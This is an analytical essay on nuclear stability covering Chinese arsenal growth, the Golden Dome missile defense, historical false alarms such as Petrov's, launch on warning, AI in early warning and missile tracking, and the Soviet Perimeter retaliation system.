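The Chinese defense ministry says that its weapons are meant to "safeguard the country's strategic security," as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* reported. Kristensen and Korda lend this some support. They think that the few warheads China may now keep on its missiles, together with the early-warning system it is building, strengthen its second-strike capability. A force of 200 warheads, most of them in storage, was vulnerable to a first strike, and a larger force is less so. But China would also want a larger force if it planned to seize Taiwan and keep the United States out of the war, so the build-up reveals little about whether its aims are defensive.

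Three rivals are harder to stabilize than two. If the United States builds enough weapons to match Russia and China combined, it will have more than Russia, and Russia will want to catch up. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes American advocates already pressing for more warheads on existing missiles in response to China. China says it will not negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

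### Golden Dome

Trump revived the idea of a nationwide shield in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, would combine interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. The Pentagon puts its cost at about $185 billion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the order's description would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and concluded that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would still overwhelm it.

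The old cost problem persists in the space layer. The CBO assumed that stopping up to ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same moment would take 7,800 satellites, because satellites in low orbit circle the earth and only a few are near the launch site at any time. That is 780 satellites for each missile, which would cost about $17 billion at $22 million apiece and last five years. A rival can cancel the gain by building one more missile for a small fraction of that. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had made several assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says that the CBO is not estimating what he is building. He hopes that directed-energy weapons and artificial intelligence will reduce the cost of each interception, and he has told Congress that the final design might leave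 out space interceptors.

Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that no defense against a major Russian or Chinese attack is in prospect, and that after seven decades and more than $500 billion, the United States has not shown that it can intercept a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear war. Supporters of missile defense mostly argue for a more limited system. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* points out that only 44 interceptors now protect the country from ICBMs, and that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. A limited system could stop an accidental launch or a North Korean salvo, and could make it harder for Russia or China to threaten a strike with a few missiles.

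The first stage, due by 2028, fits this more limited purpose. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, Guetlein described it as a way to deter attacks by rogue states and "decapitation" strikes, which are surprise attacks that kill a country's leaders before they can order a response. By Jervis's logic, protecting leaders should help crisis stability, because a president who expects to survive the first minutes of an attack has less need to decide immediately, and an enemy gains less by striking first.

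The same interceptors could also shoot down the missiles an enemy had left after an American first strike. Lamb and Grego list this "ragged retaliation" among the attacks that some experts want a limited defense to stop. With thousands of warheads, Russia can probably ignore a defense of this size, though its officials call Golden Dome a threat to strategic stability. China can be less confident because it has far fewer warheads and keeps most of them in storage. The CBO called the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how capable adversaries believe the defense to be and how they respond.

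Chinese planners choosing today how many missiles to build for the 2030s do not know what defenses the United States will build. Most of Golden Dome's design is secret, and Senate appropriators slashed the administration's $17 billion request for the program in a draft bill in November 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Guetlein's second stage is not due until 2035. The planners are in much the same position as the Americans who looked at the sites near Tallinn.

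## False alarms of nuclear attack and the minutes left to decide

A government that sees missiles on its warning screens has at most half an hour to decide what to do, and much of that time goes to finding out whether the screens are right. It has much longer to correct a mistake about how many missiles its rival will have in ten years, because better intelligence can come in before then.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how the U.S. government would spend those minutes if it were attacked with land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles in the 1970s and later became the best-known critic of the procedures he had practiced.

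| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket motors |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | Officers reach the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of U.S. Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
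| 10–17 | The president hears updates, consults and decides |
| 17–20 | The president gives an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The president has about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. The launch order is about half as long as a tweet, and nobody can call the missiles back. Radar data, the first independent check on the satellites, arrives only after the president has begun to deliberate.

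Submarine-launched missiles leave even less time. On Blair's schedule, warheads fired from close to the coast would land before the president had decided. Forden, Podvig and Postol calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that American submarine missiles fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them. Missiles from the Pacific could arrive with no warning, because Russia had no radar or satellite that could detect an attack from that direction.

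### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Its appeal is that a defender can use all its missiles before a first strike destroys them. In the earlier example of 1,000 silos, a defender that waits may be left with 40 missiles.

A declassified 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines (National Security Archive, 2019). Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" for the Soviet Union. As defense secretary later in the decade, he supported adding a version of the idea to the American war plan. By then it was practical because satellites could detect missiles soon after launch.

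Other officials thought launching on warning was reckless. In 1962, according to a witness, Robert McNamara told a general that the United States would never do it while he was in office, even if the country needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Paul Nitze, a veteran of American nuclear policy, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, pointed out that the American missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty. He also did not think the warning systems were good enough to show that an attack was under way.

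Launch on warning is a clear case of the security dilemma. It makes a country harder to disarm in a first strike, but it also endangers countries that are not planning an attack. A faulty computer in Colorado could cause deaths in Moscow, and a similar Russian policy would expose Americans to the same risk. Each government therefore has a reason to worry about the other's equipment as well as its intentions.

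Missile submarines at sea reduce the need for haste. In Blair's schedule they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed, so a president can wait and still retaliate. The weak point is nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or forbid nuclear use. An attack might destroy these before it destroyed the submarines. To address this, Ronald Reagan directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch on warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, though the option remains.

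### The alarm of November 1979

At around three in the morning on November 9, 1979, William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the report and make sure the bombers were taking off. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

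This account comes from Robert Gates, later defense secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) compares it with declassified records, which describe a less alarming event. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, later said they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. If both accounts are right, the White House received the numbers before it learned of the officers' doubts.

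The alarm came from test data simulating a Soviet attack, which had got into the live computer system that processed the sensors' data. The sensors had detected nothing, but the same attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. Officers checked the raw satellite data and found no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

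Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was there to test NORAD's computers and moved "inexplicably" into the warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted he could not reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that after the alarm the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test site.

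The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying and found the reply gratuitously insulting. The officials who wrote it were sure their forces were under control and read a Soviet complaint as an attempt to gain a political advantage. Jervis described the same mistake in Acheson's reasoning about NATO.

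A second failure followed in June 1980, when a 46-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that normally reported zero missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that officers had dismissed the alarm within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked, but asked whether the same officers, with their screens already full of false data, would have recognized a real attack that followed.

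### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, originated in a new system of warning satellites called Oko ("eye"). The Soviet Union had connected them to its command system that year to double the roughly 15 minutes' warning that ground radars gave its leaders. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

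Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. Shortly after midnight the system reported that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. The General Staff may have received the warnings automatically, because Petrov later recalled that its officers called him for more information. He told them it was a false alarm.

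Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing, according to Physics Today. The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence in the first minutes, since missiles from Montana would not yet have risen above the radar's horizon. He was mostly guessing about American strategy, and he later said he had never been completely sure. It was a good guess for 1983, when Soviet planners expected a massive strike, but an attack meant to kill leaders or disable radars could also begin with a few missiles.

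According to Forden and colleagues, the false alarm probably occurred because the satellite, the American missile field and the sun had lined up, and high clouds over Montana may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The satellite's designers had chosen a low viewing angle to avoid this kind of glare. By Petrov's account, Soviet investigators tried to blame him for the episode to avoid admitting that the system had been rushed into service.

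Petrov had doubted a warning of five missiles because they were too few, but in January 1995 a single rocket set off an alert that reached the Russian president. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radars its stages looked like those of a submarine missile, and its path crossed the route that American missiles would take to Moscow. It could therefore have been the start of a larger attack, meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the warning, and the alert ended after about ten minutes. Satellites watching the American missile fields had seen no launches. Russian experts said the episode proved that their system worked, which is fair, but by 2000 most of those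 satellites had failed, and the rest could watch for no more than 17 hours a day.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The staffs exchanged messages and moved no missiles, but some of the message formats were new, and the scenario ended in nuclear war. Soviet intelligence services had been watching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981. During the exercise, Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on heightened readiness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow was alarmed.

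If Soviet leaders prepared for war because of Able Archer, which was a rehearsal, it is an example of inadvertent escalation, in which one side does something it does not expect the other to treat as escalatory. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not believed an attack was imminent. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, warning that the United States might have put the relationship on a hair trigger without knowing it. Nate Jones, the researcher who did most to get the documents released, shares the board's view. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth. He found in Eastern European archives that the Soviet bloc's system for spotting an attack barely functioned and that the bloc's intelligence officers knew the exercise from earlier years.

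Miles has the better evidence on what the Soviet bloc's spies knew, but no document shows what the few men around the dying Yuri Andropov believed. A frightened government would put aircraft on alert, but so would a cautious one during any large NATO exercise. The American response is better documented. Leonard Perroots, the Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one, so neither side gave the other more to react to.

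### How much an alarm is worth

All these alarms were false, and there is a simple mathematical reason to expect that most will be. Suppose that a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

If the daily chance of attack is one in a million, a sensor that gives about 100 false alarms in a million days will detect about one real attack in that time, so about 1 percent of its alarms are real. If a crisis raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, about 91 percent of the same sensor's alarms are real.

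An officer who dismisses the alarm in peacetime and believes it in a crisis is reasoning correctly both times. But a government that launched on every crisis alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven. Adding a second sensor helps a great deal, for example a radar that is as good as the satellite and makes its mistakes independently.

| | Daily chance of attack: 1 in a million | Daily chance of attack: 1 in 1,000 |
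|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, and radar agrees | 99% | over 99.99% |
| Satellite alarm, but radar finds nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

NORAD checks warnings from satellites, which detect heat, against radars, which track objects. Even in a crisis, if the radars detect nothing, an alarm that seemed probably real is probably false. But radars can detect missiles only 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so a policy of launching on warning leaves very little time to decide after the most useful evidence arrives, and there may be none if the missiles come from submarines.

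Real false alarms have been more frequent than the invented rate of one in 10,000 days. In 1979, American officers held 78 conferences on signals of possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Between the start of 1979 and the autumn of 1980, four alarms were serious enough to bring in senior commanders, or about one every 160 days. At that rate, even an alarm during a crisis would be real only about 14 percent of the time. That rate already excludes many bad signals that officers filtered out, but it comes from peacetime. In a crisis, both sides fly more aircraft, move more missiles and watch more nervously, so false alarms may become more frequent just as leaders become more willing to believe them. Nobody knows the true value of *p* either, and a frightened leader will set it high.

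### Artificial intelligence in early warning

Machine learning could help sort these signals because it finds patterns in large amounts of data. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on military technology at the Pentagon, weighed the dangers and benefits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026).

The first danger is that designers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack. They would have real data on what a launch looks like, since satellites have recorded decades of test flights and space launches, but none on an attack with hundreds of missiles. An algorithm trained on simulated attacks might well have classified the alarm of November 1979 as a real attack, because that alarm was itself a simulated attack.

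Simulated data can also distort base rates. If half of the training examples are attacks, the system learns to treat an attack as an even chance. With a sensor like the one above, it would then put the probability that an alarm signals a real attack at 99.99 percent on a peaceful day, when the correct figure is 1 percent. Engineers can correct for this, but they need an estimate of how likely an attack is.

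An adversary or a third party might also hack the warning system or feed it false signals. A country that expected its rival to launch on warning would have little reason to do this, since it might be destroyed as a result, but a terrorist group or a smaller state that wanted two larger powers to fight would have more reason.

Automation may also change how warning officers behave. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to report and followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were students, not warning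 officers, and Horowitz notes that militaries can train people against the habit. But Petrov doubted his satellites partly because they were new and unreliable, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would find it harder to doubt.

Horowitz does not think that governments will blindly hand early warning to machines, because militaries want weapons that work, test them heavily and dislike giving up control. He also expects that people will tend to rely too much on a new technology while it is being oversold, and may later trust it too little when it has become better than they think. Tired and frightened officers make mistakes too, and software with data on the sun's position could have immediately flagged the reflections that caused the 1983 false alarm.

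The best argument for using AI in early warning is that faster detection could give leaders more time. On Blair's schedule, satellites see a launch within about a minute, but the president's briefing does not begin until the ninth. If software could cut that delay to two or three minutes, the president would have perhaps thirteen minutes to deliberate instead of about seven. The radars would still have to wait for the missiles to come into view, so the president would have longer to think about the same evidence. The benefit also depends on whether leaders spend the extra minutes waiting for the radars or planners treat them as a reason to keep launch on warning when faster missiles would otherwise have made it impossible.

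Outsiders know little about how far militaries have gone in using AI for nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of its nuclear command system, which by some estimates consists of 250 separate systems. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into nuclear command and control. Horowitz called the evidence on how militaries will do this "nascent" at best. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country's military uses AI is a well-kept secret.

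American policy allows the use of AI in early warning. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear weapons policy at the State Department, said on the same program that AI had to be used throughout the command system and would greatly help detection, as long as the president alone decided whether to launch. As worded, the pledge requires a person to take part in judging a warning, but it does not specify how much time that person must have or what other evidence they must see. An officer with two minutes and one screen may do little more than pass on the machine's conclusion.

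Horowitz argues that the decisive factor is how confident a government is in its second-strike capability. A government that trusts its submarines can wait for radar to confirm an attack and gains little by using software to decide faster, while one that fears losing its missiles, or losing a conventional war too quickly to respond, has more reason to automate. The Soviet Union of the 1980s, which built a partly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, fits this pattern. China may too, since land-based missiles are the core of its force. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward launch on warning. China's satellites and radars have been in use for far fewer years than the American and Russian ones, so there has been less time to learn how they fail.

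## Hidden nuclear forces and the Soviet system for automatic retaliation

A government can risk doubting a warning of attack if it is sure that some of its missiles would survive one. Silos no longer give that assurance, because satellites show an attacker where they are. The alternative is to hide the missiles. A submarine can stay hidden in the ocean for months, and a mobile launcher, a heavy truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile, can leave its base and move among forests, tunnels and back roads.

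Hidden missiles ease a security dilemma, as Jervis argued of submarines, because their owner need not rush to launch them and a rival that cannot find them gains little by striking first. But they are hard to count, so in the 1991 START treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to base road-mobile missiles inside declared areas and to park them in the open on request, where satellites could see them.

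All this depends on the rival failing to find the hidden missiles. American forces have made two major efforts to track such missiles, one at sea and one in the desert, with very different results.

### Listening for submarines

In the 1950s the U.S. Navy began laying chains of underwater microphones on the ocean floor, a network called SOSUS (Sound Surveillance System). Low-pitched sound can travel hundreds of kilometers in deep water. Cables carried the microphones' signals to stations on shore, where analysts looked for the steady tones of a submarine's pumps, engines and propellers.

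The Soviet missile submarines of the late 1960s were noisy, and their missiles could fly no more than about 3,000 kilometers. To threaten American cities, the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain and patrol in the Atlantic, where SOSUS could guide aircraft and attack submarines toward them. In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* followed one for 47 days.

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green collected the evidence for such successes in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015). They concluded that American intelligence on hidden missiles, at sea and on land, had been much better than most experts believed. Their research also covers towed sonar, intercepted radio signals, satellites and drones. Ross (2015) praised it in *Article Review 41* but expected critics to object to how often Long and Green used words such as "likely" and "could have." The critics would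 have a point, because following one submarine for weeks does not show that the Navy could have sunk every Soviet missile submarine at once. Long and Green warned readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones.

Soviet leaders discovered partly through espionage how easily the Americans were following their submarines. From 1967 John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold them the keys to coded messages, which probably revealed this. The Soviet Navy built quieter submarines and longer-range missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. The U.S. Navy then planned to hunt the submarines there. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that the American strategy of the 1980s explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

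American planners saw attacks on Soviet missile submarines as leverage in a conventional war, but Soviet leaders might have taken the losses as the start of a disarming nuclear attack. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in 1982 that naval fighting off northern Europe could cause inadvertent escalation in this way.

For some years, Soviet submarines were easier to hunt at sea than Moscow realized, and Soviet leaders were calmer than they would have been had they known. As with the vulnerable bombers of the 1950s, ignorance may have kept the peace for a time, but it was not a safe basis for peace because a single spy could reveal the vulnerability.

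### The hunt for the Scuds

In January 1991, as an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, the Iraqi army started firing modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The United States badly wanted to stop them, because an Israeli counterattack might have split the coalition. Conditions for finding the launchers were favorable, since the coalition controlled the air and much of Iraq was open desert.

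Iraqi crews drove out of hiding, fired and left within minutes. Pilots on patrol saw 42 launches but located a target well enough to attack it only eight times. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against targets connected with the missiles, mostly fixed sites, and pilots and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers. The U.S. Air Force's official survey of the air war later found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects the aircraft hit were decoys, trucks and other things that looked like launchers from the air.

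Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day after that, probably because the effort forced its crews to spend more time hiding. This helped Israel and Saudi Arabia, but a similar drop would not be enough for a country planning a nuclear first strike, since a launcher that stays hidden can still fire the next day.

### Five minutes or thirty

Iraqi crews survived largely because of the time between a sighting and the arrival of a bomb. If a launcher drives off in an unknown direction at 40 km/h, after *t* hours it can be anywhere inside a circle with an area of π × (40*t*)² square kilometers. Because the area grows with the square of the time, it is about 35 square kilometers after five minutes and about 1,260 after 30 minutes.

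Suppose that a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometers, an area of about 28 square kilometers.

| Minutes since last sighting | Farthest the launcher can be | Area to search | Fewest warheads that could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 2 |
| 15 | 10 km | 314 sq km | 12 |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 45 |
| 60 | 40 km | 5,030 sq km | 178 |

The real number of warheads would be somewhat higher, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. But a heavy truck cannot drive through a lake or a thick forest, and if it has to stay on a few known roads, the attacker has much less ground to cover.

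The delay has several parts, and artificial intelligence shortens only some of them. If a satellite passes every 20 minutes, analysts take an hour to find the launcher in its pictures, and a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher has up to 110 minutes to move, and the search area is about 16,900 square kilometers. Software that finds the launcher in one minute would cut the delay to 51 minutes and the area to about 3,600 square kilometers, but the attacker would still need more than 120 warheads to destroy one launcher.

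To cut the time to five minutes, an attacker would need to watch the launcher continuously and have a weapon close by, or one that could change course in flight. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers only 75 kilometers in five minutes. The coalition could keep aircraft that close over Iraq in 1991, but over Russia or China an attacker would first have to defeat some of the world's strongest air defenses.

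### Finding all of them

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks that AI has already changed this contest. He compares the new methods to car insurers' phone apps, which combine location, speed and braking data to learn a customer's habits and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Software can similarly combine data from satellites, drones, hacked phones and intercepted signals to track missiles, submarines and leaders. Such a system could track a launcher without watching it constantly if it knew the crew's preferred roads and refueling stops. The comparison is imperfect, because insurers' customers choose to install the app for a discount, while missile crews leave their phones behind.

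Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. They noted that engineers have spent decades improving accuracy and sensors while diplomats have negotiated cuts in the number of targets. Either may be sensible alone, but together they create a danger that few people notice. If an attacker can destroy 95 percent of its rival's launchers, 50 survive from a force of 1,000 but only five from a force of 100. Lieber and Press therefore questioned further reductions and advised governments to keep several kinds of retaliatory force in case a rival makes a breakthrough against one of them.

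Horowitz accepts that AI could help find hidden missiles but doubts that it will make a first strike attractive. An attacker has to track every launcher across a large country, send the information to its weapons and hit all the launchers almost simultaneously, while the other side is trying to hide them. A simple calculation supports his doubt. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. On average ten survive, and the chance that none do is about one in 38,000. Even at 99 percent per launcher, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

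Decoys and ordinary traffic make the search harder. Suppose the 100 launchers move among 10,000 similar trucks, and the software correctly flags 95 percent of the launchers but wrongly flags 2 percent of the trucks. Its list of 295 targets would include 200 harmless trucks. False alarms like these are the main danger for an officer watching for an attack, but an attacker with 1,500 warheads might hit everything on the list, so its main problem would be the five launchers the software missed.

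The physics of the ocean makes submarines easier to hide than to find. Modern submarines are far quieter than those that SOSUS tracked in the 1960s. Even if an underwater drone could hear one from two kilometers away, which is a generous assumption, covering a patrol area of five million square kilometers would take about 400,000 drones. Small drones have little power, and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a drone that heard a submarine would struggle to report it in time.

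A line of sensors across a narrow passage would be much cheaper. One hundred sensors with the same two-kilometer range could cover a passage 400 kilometers wide. This matters for Britain and China, whose submarines have to use known passages, though Horowitz thinks that even there the sensors would need better batteries and smaller electronics. The U.S. Office of Naval Research has been collecting ocean data to train software that tracks submarines better than people do. But a line of sensors would detect only that a submarine had gone by, and the side hunting it would still have to follow it into open water.

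James Fearon argues that easy conquest makes leaders more careful, which is somewhat reassuring even if Lieber and Press are right about the technology. A government whose missiles are easy to find has more to lose in a crisis and may avoid one. The argument is less reassuring once a crisis has begun, because a leader who expects to lose most of the country's missiles within the hour has a reason to fire them first, and the other side knows this.

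On present evidence, Lieber and Press are most persuasive about small countries with few launchers and weak air defenses, such as North Korea. Horowitz is more persuasive about Russia and about submarines in the open ocean. China lies in between, with a large territory but a smaller force than Russia's and submarines that must use known passages. In any of these cases, a government could still trust its own sensors too much. In Iraq, pilots sincerely reported destroying about 80 launchers when the true number may have been zero.

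### The Dead Hand

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if everyone who could order their launch is dead. Blair (2014) described secret US studies that concluded a few Soviet weapons could kill American political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. The United States responded with pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders or machines authority in advance to use weapons. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

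Soviet leaders disliked giving generals that power and turned to a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. The Russian missile-history site missilery.info dates the government's order for the system to August 1974 and says the original worry was that jamming might stop a launch order from reaching the missiles. Designers replaced the warhead of a long-range missile with a powerful radio transmitter so the missile could broadcast the launch order from space. The first of seven test flights took place in December 1979, and the system went on duty in January 1985.

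Blair based his description on interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. In a crisis, the General Staff, the Soviet high command, would send a radio bunker south of Moscow part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. From then on, the bunker could act alone. Its instruments checked whether it had lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons were exploding nearby. If both were true, the bunker sent a launch order through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets launched themselves and flew for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to missiles across the Soviet Union, which could then fire without their crews. A small team in the bunker carried out "certain mechanical procedures," and everything else was automatic.

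The Soviet military rehearsed the last stages of automatic retaliation on November 13, 1984. A command rocket fired from southern Russia relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40 minutes later and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights, but the flights looked like an ordinary test.

Soviet officials later disagreed about how automatic the system was. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, includes interviews with several of them. In December 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would together trigger the command rockets, and that nobody needed to push a button (*Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*). He added that the military would switch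 the system on only in a crisis. Four days later, General Andrian Danilevich, who had written much of Soviet nuclear doctrine, said that a command rocket would launch only after seismic signs of a massive strike.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted them in 1993. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had then rejected it. Surikov said Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told the interviewers that the trigger existed.

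The command rockets were certainly real, since Korobushin himself led the commission that tested them. The disagreement is over whether a person had to make the final decision to launch. Akhromeev became chief of staff in September 1984, four months before Perimeter went on duty, so the military may have deployed the rockets and the bunker without the automatic trigger. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the sensors would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. If that is right, Perimeter was an unusual form of pre-delegation, because machines controlled when the officer received the authority but the officer still chose whether to use it.

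Missilery.info reports that the command rockets came off duty in June 1995 under START and that newer systems replaced them. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

### Time to wait, in secret

Perimeter could have made a Soviet leader less likely to launch by mistake. According to Korobushin, the military would not consider an attack confirmed until radars picked up the missiles about 14 minutes before impact, and an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. A leader who wanted to launch on warning therefore had a little over ten minutes to be sure the attack was real.

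Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm is real. Launching would have a 90 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, but waiting would risk losing the ability to retaliate if the alarm was real. With Perimeter, the leader could switch on the system and wait. If the alarm came from sunlight on clouds, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch its rockets. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if everyone in the Kremlin was dead. Perimeter would also have weakened the Soviet argument for striking first. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet officials favored preemption mainly because they doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond.

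The system was itself dangerous, partly because it would be switched on only in a crisis, when accidents are hardest to interpret. According to Blair, it could order only a massive salvo, so a small strike near Moscow that also cut the city's communications might have led to the destruction of both countries. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch but that it clearly increased in a crisis.

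Secrecy wasted much of Perimeter's value as a deterrent. American planners would have been less tempted to attack the Soviet leadership if they had known that retaliation was certain. Press accounts of Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1980, suggested that the United States would target Soviet leaders and their communications early in a war. Korobushin told his interviewer, "your PD-59 would have been futile." But the Americans who drew up those plans apparently did not know that, and the public did not learn of the system until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine could not deter anyone for the same reason, because nobody had announced it.

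Soviet leaders probably had reasons to keep the system secret. Announcing it would have shown the Americans which bunker to destroy and which radio frequencies to jam, and revealed that Moscow feared for its command system. The secret system calmed the Soviet side without making the Americans more cautious. In terms of the earlier formula, Perimeter raised the real cost of an American first strike but barely changed the cost that Americans expected.

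Britain has a simpler solution, which relies on submarines surviving an attack and needs no sensors. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are public knowledge, but their contents are secret, so an attacker cannot count on a British surrender.

### Automated threats

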